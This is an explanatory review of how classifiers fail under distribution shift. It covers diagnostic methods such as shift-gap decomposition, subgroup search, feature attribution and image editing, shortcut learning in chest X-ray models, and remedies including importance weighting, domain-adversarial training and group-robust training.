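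Just before its final step, a network represents each image as a point in a high-dimensional space, so the images of one class form a cloud. Chou and colleagues focus on two properties of these clouds. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud's variation matters for separating the classes. Effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1, is low when the network has removed variation within a class without making the classes much easier to separate.

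The two properties come from a formula for how easily flat boundaries can separate P clouds:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension, Ψ the effective utility and R the spread of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin. N is the number of randomly chosen dimensions the network needs to keep for the clouds to remain separable at least half the time. A smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, so we might expect it to be a good sign.

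Chou and colleagues found the opposite for unfamiliar classes. They trained several types of network on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all reaching 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classes. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility did worse on the new classes, while in-distribution accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor.

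They also tested the markers on published ImageNet models that come in an older and a newer version. The newer version always has higher ImageNet accuracy. For one model, RegNet Y 1.6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.9% between versions, while effective dimension fell from 11.1 to 8.6. With a new linear classifier, the model's accuracy at recognising types of car fell from 53.9% to 40.6%.

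For 14 pairs of versions in the published table, the markers gave a clear prediction of which version would do better on nine other datasets. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 40. Eight of the 14 pairs are RegNets, so the evidence is less broad than these totals suggest. For the three pairs of vision transformers, a different kind of network, the predictions were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. Other geometric measures did about as well overall, with accuracies of 62% to 76%.

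These markers don't provide a general scale of failure either. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, they stopped predicting performance well, and ID accuracy became the best predictor. In the main experiments, "OOD performance" means how useful the features are for learning new classes, not whether the original classifier still gives correct answers. Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility reflect reliance on a few shortcut features, which is plausible, but they did not identify any such features in the networks.

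A marker based only on ID data also can't predict how severe a particular failure will be, because the severity depends on the data the model is later given and the marker's value doesn't. It can help researchers choose between models, but it can't place domain shift and shortcut learning on one continuum.

### One scale or several?

A scale of severity works best when only one thing changes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained networks to tell birds from cats using upright photographs and photographs rotated by 60°, then tested them at angles from 30° to 150°. More training data reduced the error when the test rotations were slightly beyond those in training, but when they were far beyond, the error stayed high and sometimes rose as data were added. Blur had a similar effect. The angle of rotation and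 the amount of blur are natural scales, and a model's position on them helps to predict whether more data of the same kind will reduce its error.

Comparing different kinds of change is harder. In the same study, networks trained on one photograph collection and tested on another kept improving with more data, so a complete change of collection did not have the same effect as a severe rotation. To place both on one continuum, we would have to decide how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a new collection.

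The answer to such a question depends on the model. Suppose one customer's animals often stand on the unusual ground, and another customer's camera has a smeared lens that hides the animals' outlines but leaves the colour of the ground visible. The shift gaps might be as follows (these figures are also invented).

| Change | Gap for a classifier that uses the ground | Gap for a classifier that uses shape |
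|---|---|---|
| More animals on the unusual ground | 17 points | 0 points |
| Smeared lens | 0 points | 17 points |

The first change is more severe for one classifier and the second for the other, so no ranking of the two changes can be right for both, however we measure the distance between the datasets. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring diversity shift and correlation shift separately instead of combining them into one number. The reversed accuracy lines reflect the same problem, since the ranking of models also depends on the shift.

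A scale of severity and a classification of causes can therefore both be right, provided that the scale describes the outcome for a particular model on particular data. The categories of cause do not correspond to successive ranges on that scale. Both customers in the table could report a loss of 17 points, and the developer could use that number to judge how urgent the problem was, but she would still have to find out whether to investigate the camera or the ground under the cows.

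## How can you tell which failure a model has?

When a classifier loses accuracy in use, a developer can narrow down the cause with a series of tests. Checking the error rates first makes sense because they determine which of the more laborious tests are worth running.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error on fresh ID data | The size of the generalisation gap | Whether the model relies on a shortcut |
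| Measure the error on labelled data from the place of use | The size of the shift gap | What changed |
| Split the shift gap by type of shift | Whether the inputs changed or their relation to the label | Which features the model relies on |
| Search for affected subgroups and features | Where the loss is concentrated | Whether a flagged feature is the real cause |
| Edit a suspicious feature in the inputs | Whether the model relies on that feature | Shortcuts that nobody has thought of |

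### Two error rates to measure first

If the error on fresh ID data is about as high as the error in use, the shift is not the main problem, and the developer should look for overfitting, wrong labels or a weak class. If the ID error is low, she can rule out serious in-distribution degradation, provided the data are fresh. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) kept each patient's X-rays in the same part of the data wherever they could identify patients. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising patients from its training set. But a low ID error doesn't rule out a shortcut, because shortcuts work on ID data.

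The next step is to label some data from the setting where the model is used. Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed but, as in the example of the clinic, not whether the change harms the model's performance.

The new labels should follow the same rules as the old ones. At one of the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied, the labelling software counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other hospitals used. A model moved between such hospitals could lose accuracy even if it read X-rays just as well. To check for this, the same people can relabel a sample from both hospitals.

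If a model's error on the shifted data is no higher than on fresh in-distribution data, the shift has done no net harm there. The model may still rely on a shortcut that works on both datasets.

### Splitting the shift gap into three terms

A shift gap can come from a change in the inputs, a change in their relation to the label, or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each contributes when there are enough labelled examples from the new setting to evaluate a model but not to train one.

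The main difficulty is that the relation of label to input can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. If all the night photographs come from the customer, nobody knows how often the model would have been wrong on night photographs from the old source. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in training and in use, its frequency in S is proportional to

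p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is zero if x is missing from either place.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x in the training distribution P, and R_Q(x) its average loss on the same input in the distribution in use, Q. Writing E_S for an average over the inputs in S, and likewise for P and Q,

shift gap = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel. Only the mix of inputs changes within the first and third pairs of brackets, and only the relation between input and label changes within the second.

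Suppose the cow-and-camel developer compares photographs by time of day and finds these (invented) figures.

| | Day | Dusk | Night | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the old source | 75% | 25% | 0% | |
| Share of the customer's photographs | 25% | 25% | 50% | |
| Share of the shared distribution | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Error in the old source | 4% | 20% | Unknown | 8% |
| Error at the customer's | 4% | 30% | 33% | 25% |

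On the shared mix of 60% day and 40% dusk, the error is 10.4% with the old source's error rates and 14.4% with the customer's. The 17-point shift gap therefore divides as follows.

| Term | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% − 8% | Difficult inputs that were already in the training data have become more common | 2.4 points |
| 14.4% − 10.4% | The model does worse on the same inputs | 4.0 points |
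| 25% − 14.4% | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training | 10.6 points |

Real inputs have too many features for a table like this, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which source each input came from. They weight each example from the old source by the classifier's probability that it came from the new source, and each example from the new source by the probability that it came from the old one. In an equal mixture of the two sources, a daytime photograph has a 25% chance of being the customer's and a dusk photograph has a 50% chance. Applying these weights to the old source's mix of 75% day and 25% dusk gives the shared mix of 60% day and 40% dusk. The weights need a correction if the two samples differ in size.

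Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two terms for changed inputs is partly arbitrary. Other definitions of the shared distribution are possible, but these led to similar conclusions in their experiments.

The middle term covers only shared inputs, so a new labelling rule for night photographs would count towards the last term. The middle term also includes the effect of any change that the chosen features don't record. In the example, a smeared lens might have made the dusk photographs harder, and a comparison by time of day can't distinguish that from a new labelling rule.

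### Employment records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Both figures come from data outside the training set, so overfitting does not explain the difference. In the decomposition, much of the drop in accuracy fell under the middle term, a changed relation between input and label.

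The team had deliberately created this change by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same values in the remaining columns had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the team retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, with education included, it reached 70% in Maryland.

They also tested models trained on two biased samples. The first sample contained only people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed most of that model's loss on the general population to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The second sample contained people of all ages but too many young ones, and the term for familiar but difficult inputs was larger. Reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Because the team introduced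 the bias in each test, these results show that the method can recover a known cause, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

The satellite experiment involved classifying land use in images taken from 2016 onwards, using training images from before 2013. DANN, a domain adaptation method that trains a network to produce features that look alike in both domains, did no better than ordinary training. To find out why, Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to the features in each network's second-to-last layer. With ordinary training, most of the loss in performance came from changes in how often the features occurred. DANN reduced that part but greatly increased the part caused by changes in the relation between features and labels. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that making features match across domains can make their labels disagree.

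You can't tell from the decomposition which rule a model has learned. A classifier that uses only the ground is wrong about the 8% of animals on unusual ground in the old source and the 25% at the customer's. If the photographs are clear enough to determine every label, this 17-point loss falls entirely under changed inputs (4.8 points for familiar inputs and 12.2 for rarer ones). A classifier that uses shape and fails because of a smeared lens could also have a 17-point loss that falls under changed inputs. To tell the two apart, the developer has to test the models themselves.

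### Finding the affected subgroup

A small average loss can hide a large one in part of the data, as it did for the camels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method of searching tabular data for badly affected subgroups.

The user first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether performance has fallen by more than that amount in any subgroup of at least that size. It runs separate tests for a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and label. It uses one part of the data to propose a subgroup and the rest to test it, which guards against subgroups that look bad only by chance.

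If a test finds a subgroup, SHIFT tests possible explanations. For each candidate set of variables, it estimates how performance would have changed if only those variables had shifted, and flags the set unless the data contradict this explanation. A flag therefore means only that the data did not rule the explanation out, and wrong explanations could also be flagged when there is little data.

One case study used a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points when the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT most strongly flagged the variable for the number of emergency visits, and Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the team corrected the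 extraction, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup. The extraction difference had caused that part of the loss, so collecting more data on the new patients would have been a poor response.

In another study, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the people in Louisiana, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and flagged demographic variables. The team compared updates to the model by their area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73. Updating it only for the affected subgroup and the flagged variables raised it to 0.75, although the confidence intervals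 of the two updates overlap.

SHIFT can also miss problems. In simulations with a known affected subgroup, it detected changed inputs in 94% of trials but a changed relation between inputs and label in only 56%. The alternatives did worse, but a negative result from SHIFT still doesn't prove that every group is safe.

### Finding the features whose meaning changed

When the relation of label to input has changed, the next thing to find out is which features are involved. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present a method for this called SGShift. It keeps the old model as it is and adds a correction:

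new score = old score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the features. SGShift chooses the δ values by minimising the loss on labelled data from the new place plus a penalty, λ · Σ|δⱼ|. The penalty sets most of the δ values to zero. The features with non-zero values are those whose relation to the label seems to have changed.

Some features might keep a non-zero value by chance. One version of the method, SGShift-K, therefore adds an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but gives no further information about the label. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it contributes clearly more than its copy.

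Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three healthcare datasets with simulated labels, so they knew which features had changed. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked these features above the others. When only a few features had changed, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on average, while the best of three simpler methods scored between 0.76 and 0.83. On one dataset, 100 labelled examples from the new domain were enough to find more than half of the changed features, with 5% false positives.

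Results on real changes are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. For a model that predicts hospitalisation with COVID-19, the top feature after the Omicron variant arrived was respiratory failure, which had become a weaker predictor. This agrees with medical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease.

Another model used gene activity to predict lupus, an autoimmune disease. It had an AUC of 1.0 in Europeans and 0.84 in Asians, and SGShift-K selected six of 1,000 genes to explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues found biological reasons why these genes might matter, but they warn that the method does not identify causes. The perfect score is also worth rechecking on new European patients, because the data included only 149 Europeans and part of the gap could be due to overfitting.

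A correction can also make up for flaws in the old model. If the model already made errors on elderly patients and the new hospital has more such patients, a correction for age will help even though the relation between age and disease hasn't changed. A variant, SGShift-A, tries to separate such flaws from real changes by fitting one correction to both hospitals and a second to the new hospital alone. This works only if the model's original flaws are similar at both.

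### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Early evidence on shortcuts in medical imaging shows why good results on fresh in-distribution data are not enough. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% from each of the other two sources.

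A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both sources combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. The combined AUC can be higher because it also compares patients across hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from the Indiana hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.815.

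A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was the metal token that marks the patient's left or right side, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

This shows only that the shortcut was available. To find out whether pneumonia models would use it, Zech and colleagues created training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied how many of the cases came from each source.

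| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on fresh data from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on new in-distribution data, but their scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, and their confidence intervals overlap. Still, the growing difference between the two columns is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut.

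Testing within one hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

### COVID-19 and later evidence

Two years later, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis, which made such shortcuts almost unavoidable. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset from 408 positive images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Models trained on it did well on new in-distribution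 data but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations before attributing the performance gap to shortcuts. Simpler models had the same gap, so it wasn't caused by overly complex models. Concept shift was also possible, because images chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish X-rays were labelled using laboratory tests, so some positive patients' lungs might look normal. But the gap remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

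One study of COVID-19 detection from X-rays found that a model's performance at a new hospital can overstate how much it has learned about disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the original data and the new hospital's data, and some differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both. A model that used these features could keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital without detecting COVID-19.

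Later studies have looked for such problems in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used "shortcut detectives", models certified to detect particular cues such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, its cue is correlated with the diagnosis in that dataset. Sharpness and contrast were correlated with the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such a correlation is evidence of a spurious cue in the data, but it does not show that any diagnostic model uses that cue as a shortcut. A negative result applies only to the cues that the detectives can detect.

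Shortcut learning is still a problem in radiology. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls it a major reason why a review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable radiology models. The paper warns that adding data does not necessarily help, and it presents software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests images for people to inspect.

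### Editing the suspicious feature

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to change only that feature, such as the background behind a bird, and see whether the model's predictions change. DeGrave and colleagues edited the left and right markers on X-rays, which differed in style between the sources of positive and negative images.

In one pair of images, swapping the markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. The swap therefore multiplied the odds by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one, although the patients' lungs looked the same as before.

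Any edit makes an image slightly unnatural, which could itself affect the model's output. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an image, where they usually appeared in the source of the positive images, also raised the log odds, by 6.57.

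These edits show that the model relied on the markers and on positioning for the images tested. To find out how many errors this reliance causes, a tester would have to edit many images and count the changed answers. The method also works only if the tester already suspects the right feature.

Some features, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, are hard to edit because they affect the whole image, and they may also be medically relevant. Brown and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for these cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They train several versions of a model with age prediction as a second task, encouraging or discouraging it to vary how strongly the model's internal features encode age. If the difference in performance between age groups grows as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If the difference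 stays the same, something else is probably causing it. The test requires repeated training. It also requires a recorded value for the suspected attribute, so it can't reveal a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody recorded.

### What explanation maps respond to

Explanation maps seem to help find unsuspected shortcuts. A map, usually shown as a coloured overlay, scores each pixel by how much it influenced the model's answer. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the markers, the edges of the images and the shoulders, and the team used these results to choose what to edit.

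Recent evidence suggests that a map alone is not enough. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. The table shows each network's AUC on new photographs of all three kinds.

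| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common on both | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Equally common on both | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on images where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs clearly relied on it, since their accuracy fell the most when it no longer helped predict the class. If importance maps showed what a network has learned, they should have given the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

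All five mapping methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever photographs the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter that used no network produced similar maps.

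Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how much part of an image stands out. In another test that supports this, they reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values, and retrained the networks. The photographs looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but two of the methods now gave watermarked areas less importance than the same areas without a watermark.

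Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may have been accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so a watermark can affect a network that has never seen one. A map that highlights the watermark could be correctly showing this sensitivity, but it would still mislead a developer who took it as evidence of a shortcut learned in training.

The experiments used one type of network and simple, conspicuous changes to photographs, so they don't show that every map is uninformative. They do support DeGrave and colleagues' method of using maps to identify possible features and then editing images to test them. A map that highlights only the lungs is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, because less conspicuous cues may not stand out on the map.

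### Early warning during training

All of these tests examine a finished model. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, October 2026) tested whether the course of training can predict a failure before it happens. The warning signal uses only in-distribution data, like the geometric markers of Chou and colleagues and unlike Decision Pattern Shift.

In a deliberately simple task, small convolutional networks learned to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that always indicated the correct group. The out-of-distribution test used the same digits without the pixel. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a while, then diverged. Monin counted a run as degraded once the gap exceeded five points and stayed above that level for most of the next 90 steps.

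At each step, a simple statistical model, the predictor, forecast whether degradation would begin within the next 200 steps. It used nine measurements, including the training loss, the size of the weight changes and the network's confidence. For each measurement, it received the current value and the average, spread and trend over the last 100 steps.

Half of the test windows came shortly before degradation and half came earlier, so guessing would score 50%. The predictor was right 74% of the time on new runs of the same kind of network. A predictor given only the number of training steps scored 50%, so the full predictor's accuracy did not come simply from degradation happening at a typical time. In runs that never degraded, the full predictor, which also used recent history, raised false alarms in about 3% of windows, compared with 75% to 82% for a version that used only current values.

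Monin then applied the predictor to a different kind of network without retraining it.

| Measurements used | Same kind of network | Different kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy only | 66% | 65% |
| Weights and gradients only | 65% | 38% |

Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers. Confidence and entropy each have the same meaning in every classifier, but the size of the weights and the size of the gradients depend on the network's design, which probably explains why those two measures transferred so badly. The test on the other kind of network covered only 49 runs, all of which eventually degraded, so it can't show how often the predictor would raise false alarms there.

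Monin also used the OOD test results to choose which runs to include, excluding those that degraded too early to provide a long enough history. The predictor never received OOD data, but it learned from runs in which the failure always came from the same shortcut and the same shift. A developer who wanted a similar alarm for another problem would first need a collection of training runs that had already failed in that way.

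## Which remedies suit which failure?

Each common remedy relies on an assumption about what went wrong, so a developer needs a diagnosis before choosing one.

| Diagnosis | Usual remedy | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution degradation | More data, cleaner labels, regularisation | The data in use come from the old source |
| Covariate shift | Importance weighting | Every kind of input in use also occurs in training |
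| Label shift | Correcting the class frequencies | Each class looks the same as before |
| Concept shift | New labels or new features | They capture the changed relation of label to input |
| Domain shift | Domain-adversarial training, data augmentation | The difference between sources is irrelevant to the label |
| Subpopulation shift and shortcuts | Group-robust training, last-layer retraining | The developer knows or can guess the groups that matter |

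### More data and regularisation

More data from the original source reduces overfitting. In the farm-animal example, where the model missed most camels, the developer should collect more examples of camels in particular. If the labels are wrong, she should correct them instead, and if two classes mean the same thing, she should merge them.

If collecting more data is too expensive, regularisation can limit how closely the model fits the sample. L2 regularisation penalises the squared size of the weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and early stopping ends training before the model has memorised its examples. These methods don't change which features predict the label in the training source, so they give no general protection against shortcuts. A high learning rate may protect more against them. Barsbey and colleagues found that it compared favourably with other settings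 and regularisers at producing networks that resist shortcuts and are easy to compress.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still valid but the mix of inputs is wrong. Importance weighting corrects the mix by multiplying the loss on each training example by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is the frequency of input x in training and q(x) its frequency in use. If R(x) is the model's average loss on x, then

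Σ p(x) · w(x) · R(x) = Σ q(x) · R(x)

because p(x) cancels. The weighted training loss therefore equals the loss in use. Developers can estimate the weights without new labels by training a second classifier to tell the two sources apart in an equal mixture. If it gives a photograph a probability s of coming from the new source, the weight is s/(1 − s).

The cancellation fails where p(x) is zero. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss is correct if the training support covers everything that occurs in use, and too low otherwise. The earlier comparison of photographs by time of day, now assuming the same error rates in both places, shows how large the difference can be.

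| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the old source | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of the customer's photographs | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1 | Undefined |
| Error | 4% | 20% | 33% |

The weighted training error is 0.75 × 1/3 × 4% + 0.25 × 1 × 20% = 6%, but the error on the customer's photographs is 22.5%. The missing 16.5 points come from night photographs, which the training data don't contain. If the customer sent equal numbers of day and dusk photographs and no night ones, the weights would be 2/3 and 2, and the weighted training error would be 12%, which would match the customer's error.

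Fang and colleagues handle the missing region with a small labelled sample from the place of use. Their method estimates which of these examples lie outside the support of the original training data and adds them directly to the training set. It uses the rest to calculate weights. The method worked better than ordinary weighting when the support had changed. They warn that existing tests can detect a shift without showing whether the support has changed.

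Weighting can also have little effect on large neural networks. When a model is too simple to be right everywhere, the weights influence where it makes its mistakes, but a network that fits every training example has no training errors for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. L2 regularisation restored some of it, but dropout did not. The strength of the L2 penalty is hard to choose, however, because it has no obvious connection to the size of the shift.

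Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation of why the effect of importance weighting fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) observed the same fading on CIFAR-10. Most of the evidence concerns class weights. The 2025 project also tested covariate shift, but the results were inconclusive.

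### Correcting class frequencies for label shift

For label shift, the weight depends only on the class: q(y)/p(y). A developer can use it in training, or leave the model alone and correct its probabilities:

q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

In the clinic's outbreak, the share of people who are ill rises from 10% to 30%. The weight is 3 for "ill" and 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for "healthy". A positive result used to mean a 33% chance of illness. Multiplying 33% by 3 and 67% by 0.78, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the correct figure of 66%. This correction can't fade during training because it involves no training, but it requires the model's original probabilities to be accurate.

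The clinic worked out the new prevalence from the share of positive results and the test's known error rates. With more classes, the same calculation becomes a set of linear equations, one for each class the model can predict. The solution is unreliable if the model often confuses two of the classes.

The correction is also wrong if the type of shift has been misidentified. If the clinic's rise in positive results was really covariate shift, the correction would wrongly double the estimated risk of every patient who tested positive.

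### New labels or new features for concept shift

When the relation between inputs and labels has changed, some old labels may be wrong for the new setting, and changing the mix of inputs can't correct them. Sometimes adding a feature is enough, as when including education in the employment model restored its accuracy in Maryland. If annotators have adopted a different rule, the developer needs labels that follow it.

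Some of the old data may still be useful. Fang and colleagues weight each pair of input and label by q(x,y)/p(x,y). Suppose annotators used to label photographs of a cow and a camel by the larger animal and now label them by the nearer one. Old photographs in which the larger animal is also the nearer one keep their weight, and the rest get a weight of zero. But a photograph of a large cow behind a small camel was always labelled "cow" in the old data and should now be labelled "camel". The pairing of such a photograph with "camel" lies outside the old support, so only new labels can supply it.

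### Domain-adversarial training and augmentation for domain shift

Domain-adversarial training, or DANN, tries to remove the differences between sources from a network's features. It trains a feature extractor alongside two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the features and one that predicts the domain. The domain classifier learns to recognise the source, while the extractor minimises

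label loss − λ · domain loss

so it learns features that help with the label and make the source hard to recognise. The constant λ controls the balance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe a simpler relative called CORAL, which matches only the mean and covariance of the features across domains. Both suit differences such as a new tissue stain. They are riskier when the domains contain different proportions of each class, as Zhao and colleagues proved.

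Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Suppose the ground predicts the animal correctly 92% of the time at one farm and 75% at another, while shape is equally reliable at both. The best weight for the ground differs between the farms, so IRM should drop it. If the ground were 92% reliable at both farms, the training data would not lead IRM to drop it.

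Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images, for example with different colours or crops. The alterations should resemble changes the model will meet and leave the label valid. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found that random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmed performance on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. A network such as CycleGAN can also learn the alterations, for example how to translate an image from one hospital's style into another's.

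### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the result. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over all models, the largest R_g among the groups g

where R_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the largest errors.

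Fixed weights can break a spurious correlation more directly. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight each example with label y and background v by

u(y,v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y,v)

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, half of them cows, and 92% of each animal stand on their usual ground.

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
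|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 4,600 | 0.25/0.46 = 0.54 | 2,500 |
| Cows on sand | 400 | 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 | 2,500 |
| Camels on sand | 4,600 | 0.54 | 2,500 |
| Camels on grass | 400 | 6.25 | 2,500 |

A rule based on the ground has an error of 8% before weighting and 50% after it. If a rule based on shape has an error of 12% in every group, weighting leaves it at 12%, so training now favours shape. Weighting also increases sampling error, since 800 photographs carry half the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted set is only as informative as about 2,900 equally weighted photographs. Makar and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a penalty that makes the network's features similar on both backgrounds. The method also needs some examples of every combination, because no weight can make up for a missing one, such as cows on sand.

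Last-layer retraining takes less computation than retraining the whole network. The developer freezes the trained network's features and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data with balanced groups (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*). This can work only if the network has already learned the relevant features but gives them too little weight.

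Balancing the known groups can leave an unknown shortcut in place. Ghaznavi and colleagues illustrate this with pictures that have two spurious features, only one of them labelled. Their method, EVaLS, doesn't use group labels. It retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples in each class, on the theory that high-loss examples often belong to small groups.

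### Two large comparisons

Remedies match failures less reliably in experiments than in theory. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test for methods meant to work on unseen domains. Their preprint compared nine methods on seven image datasets, and in the 2021 version they extended this to 14 methods and 58,000 trained models. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tuned every method in the same way. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

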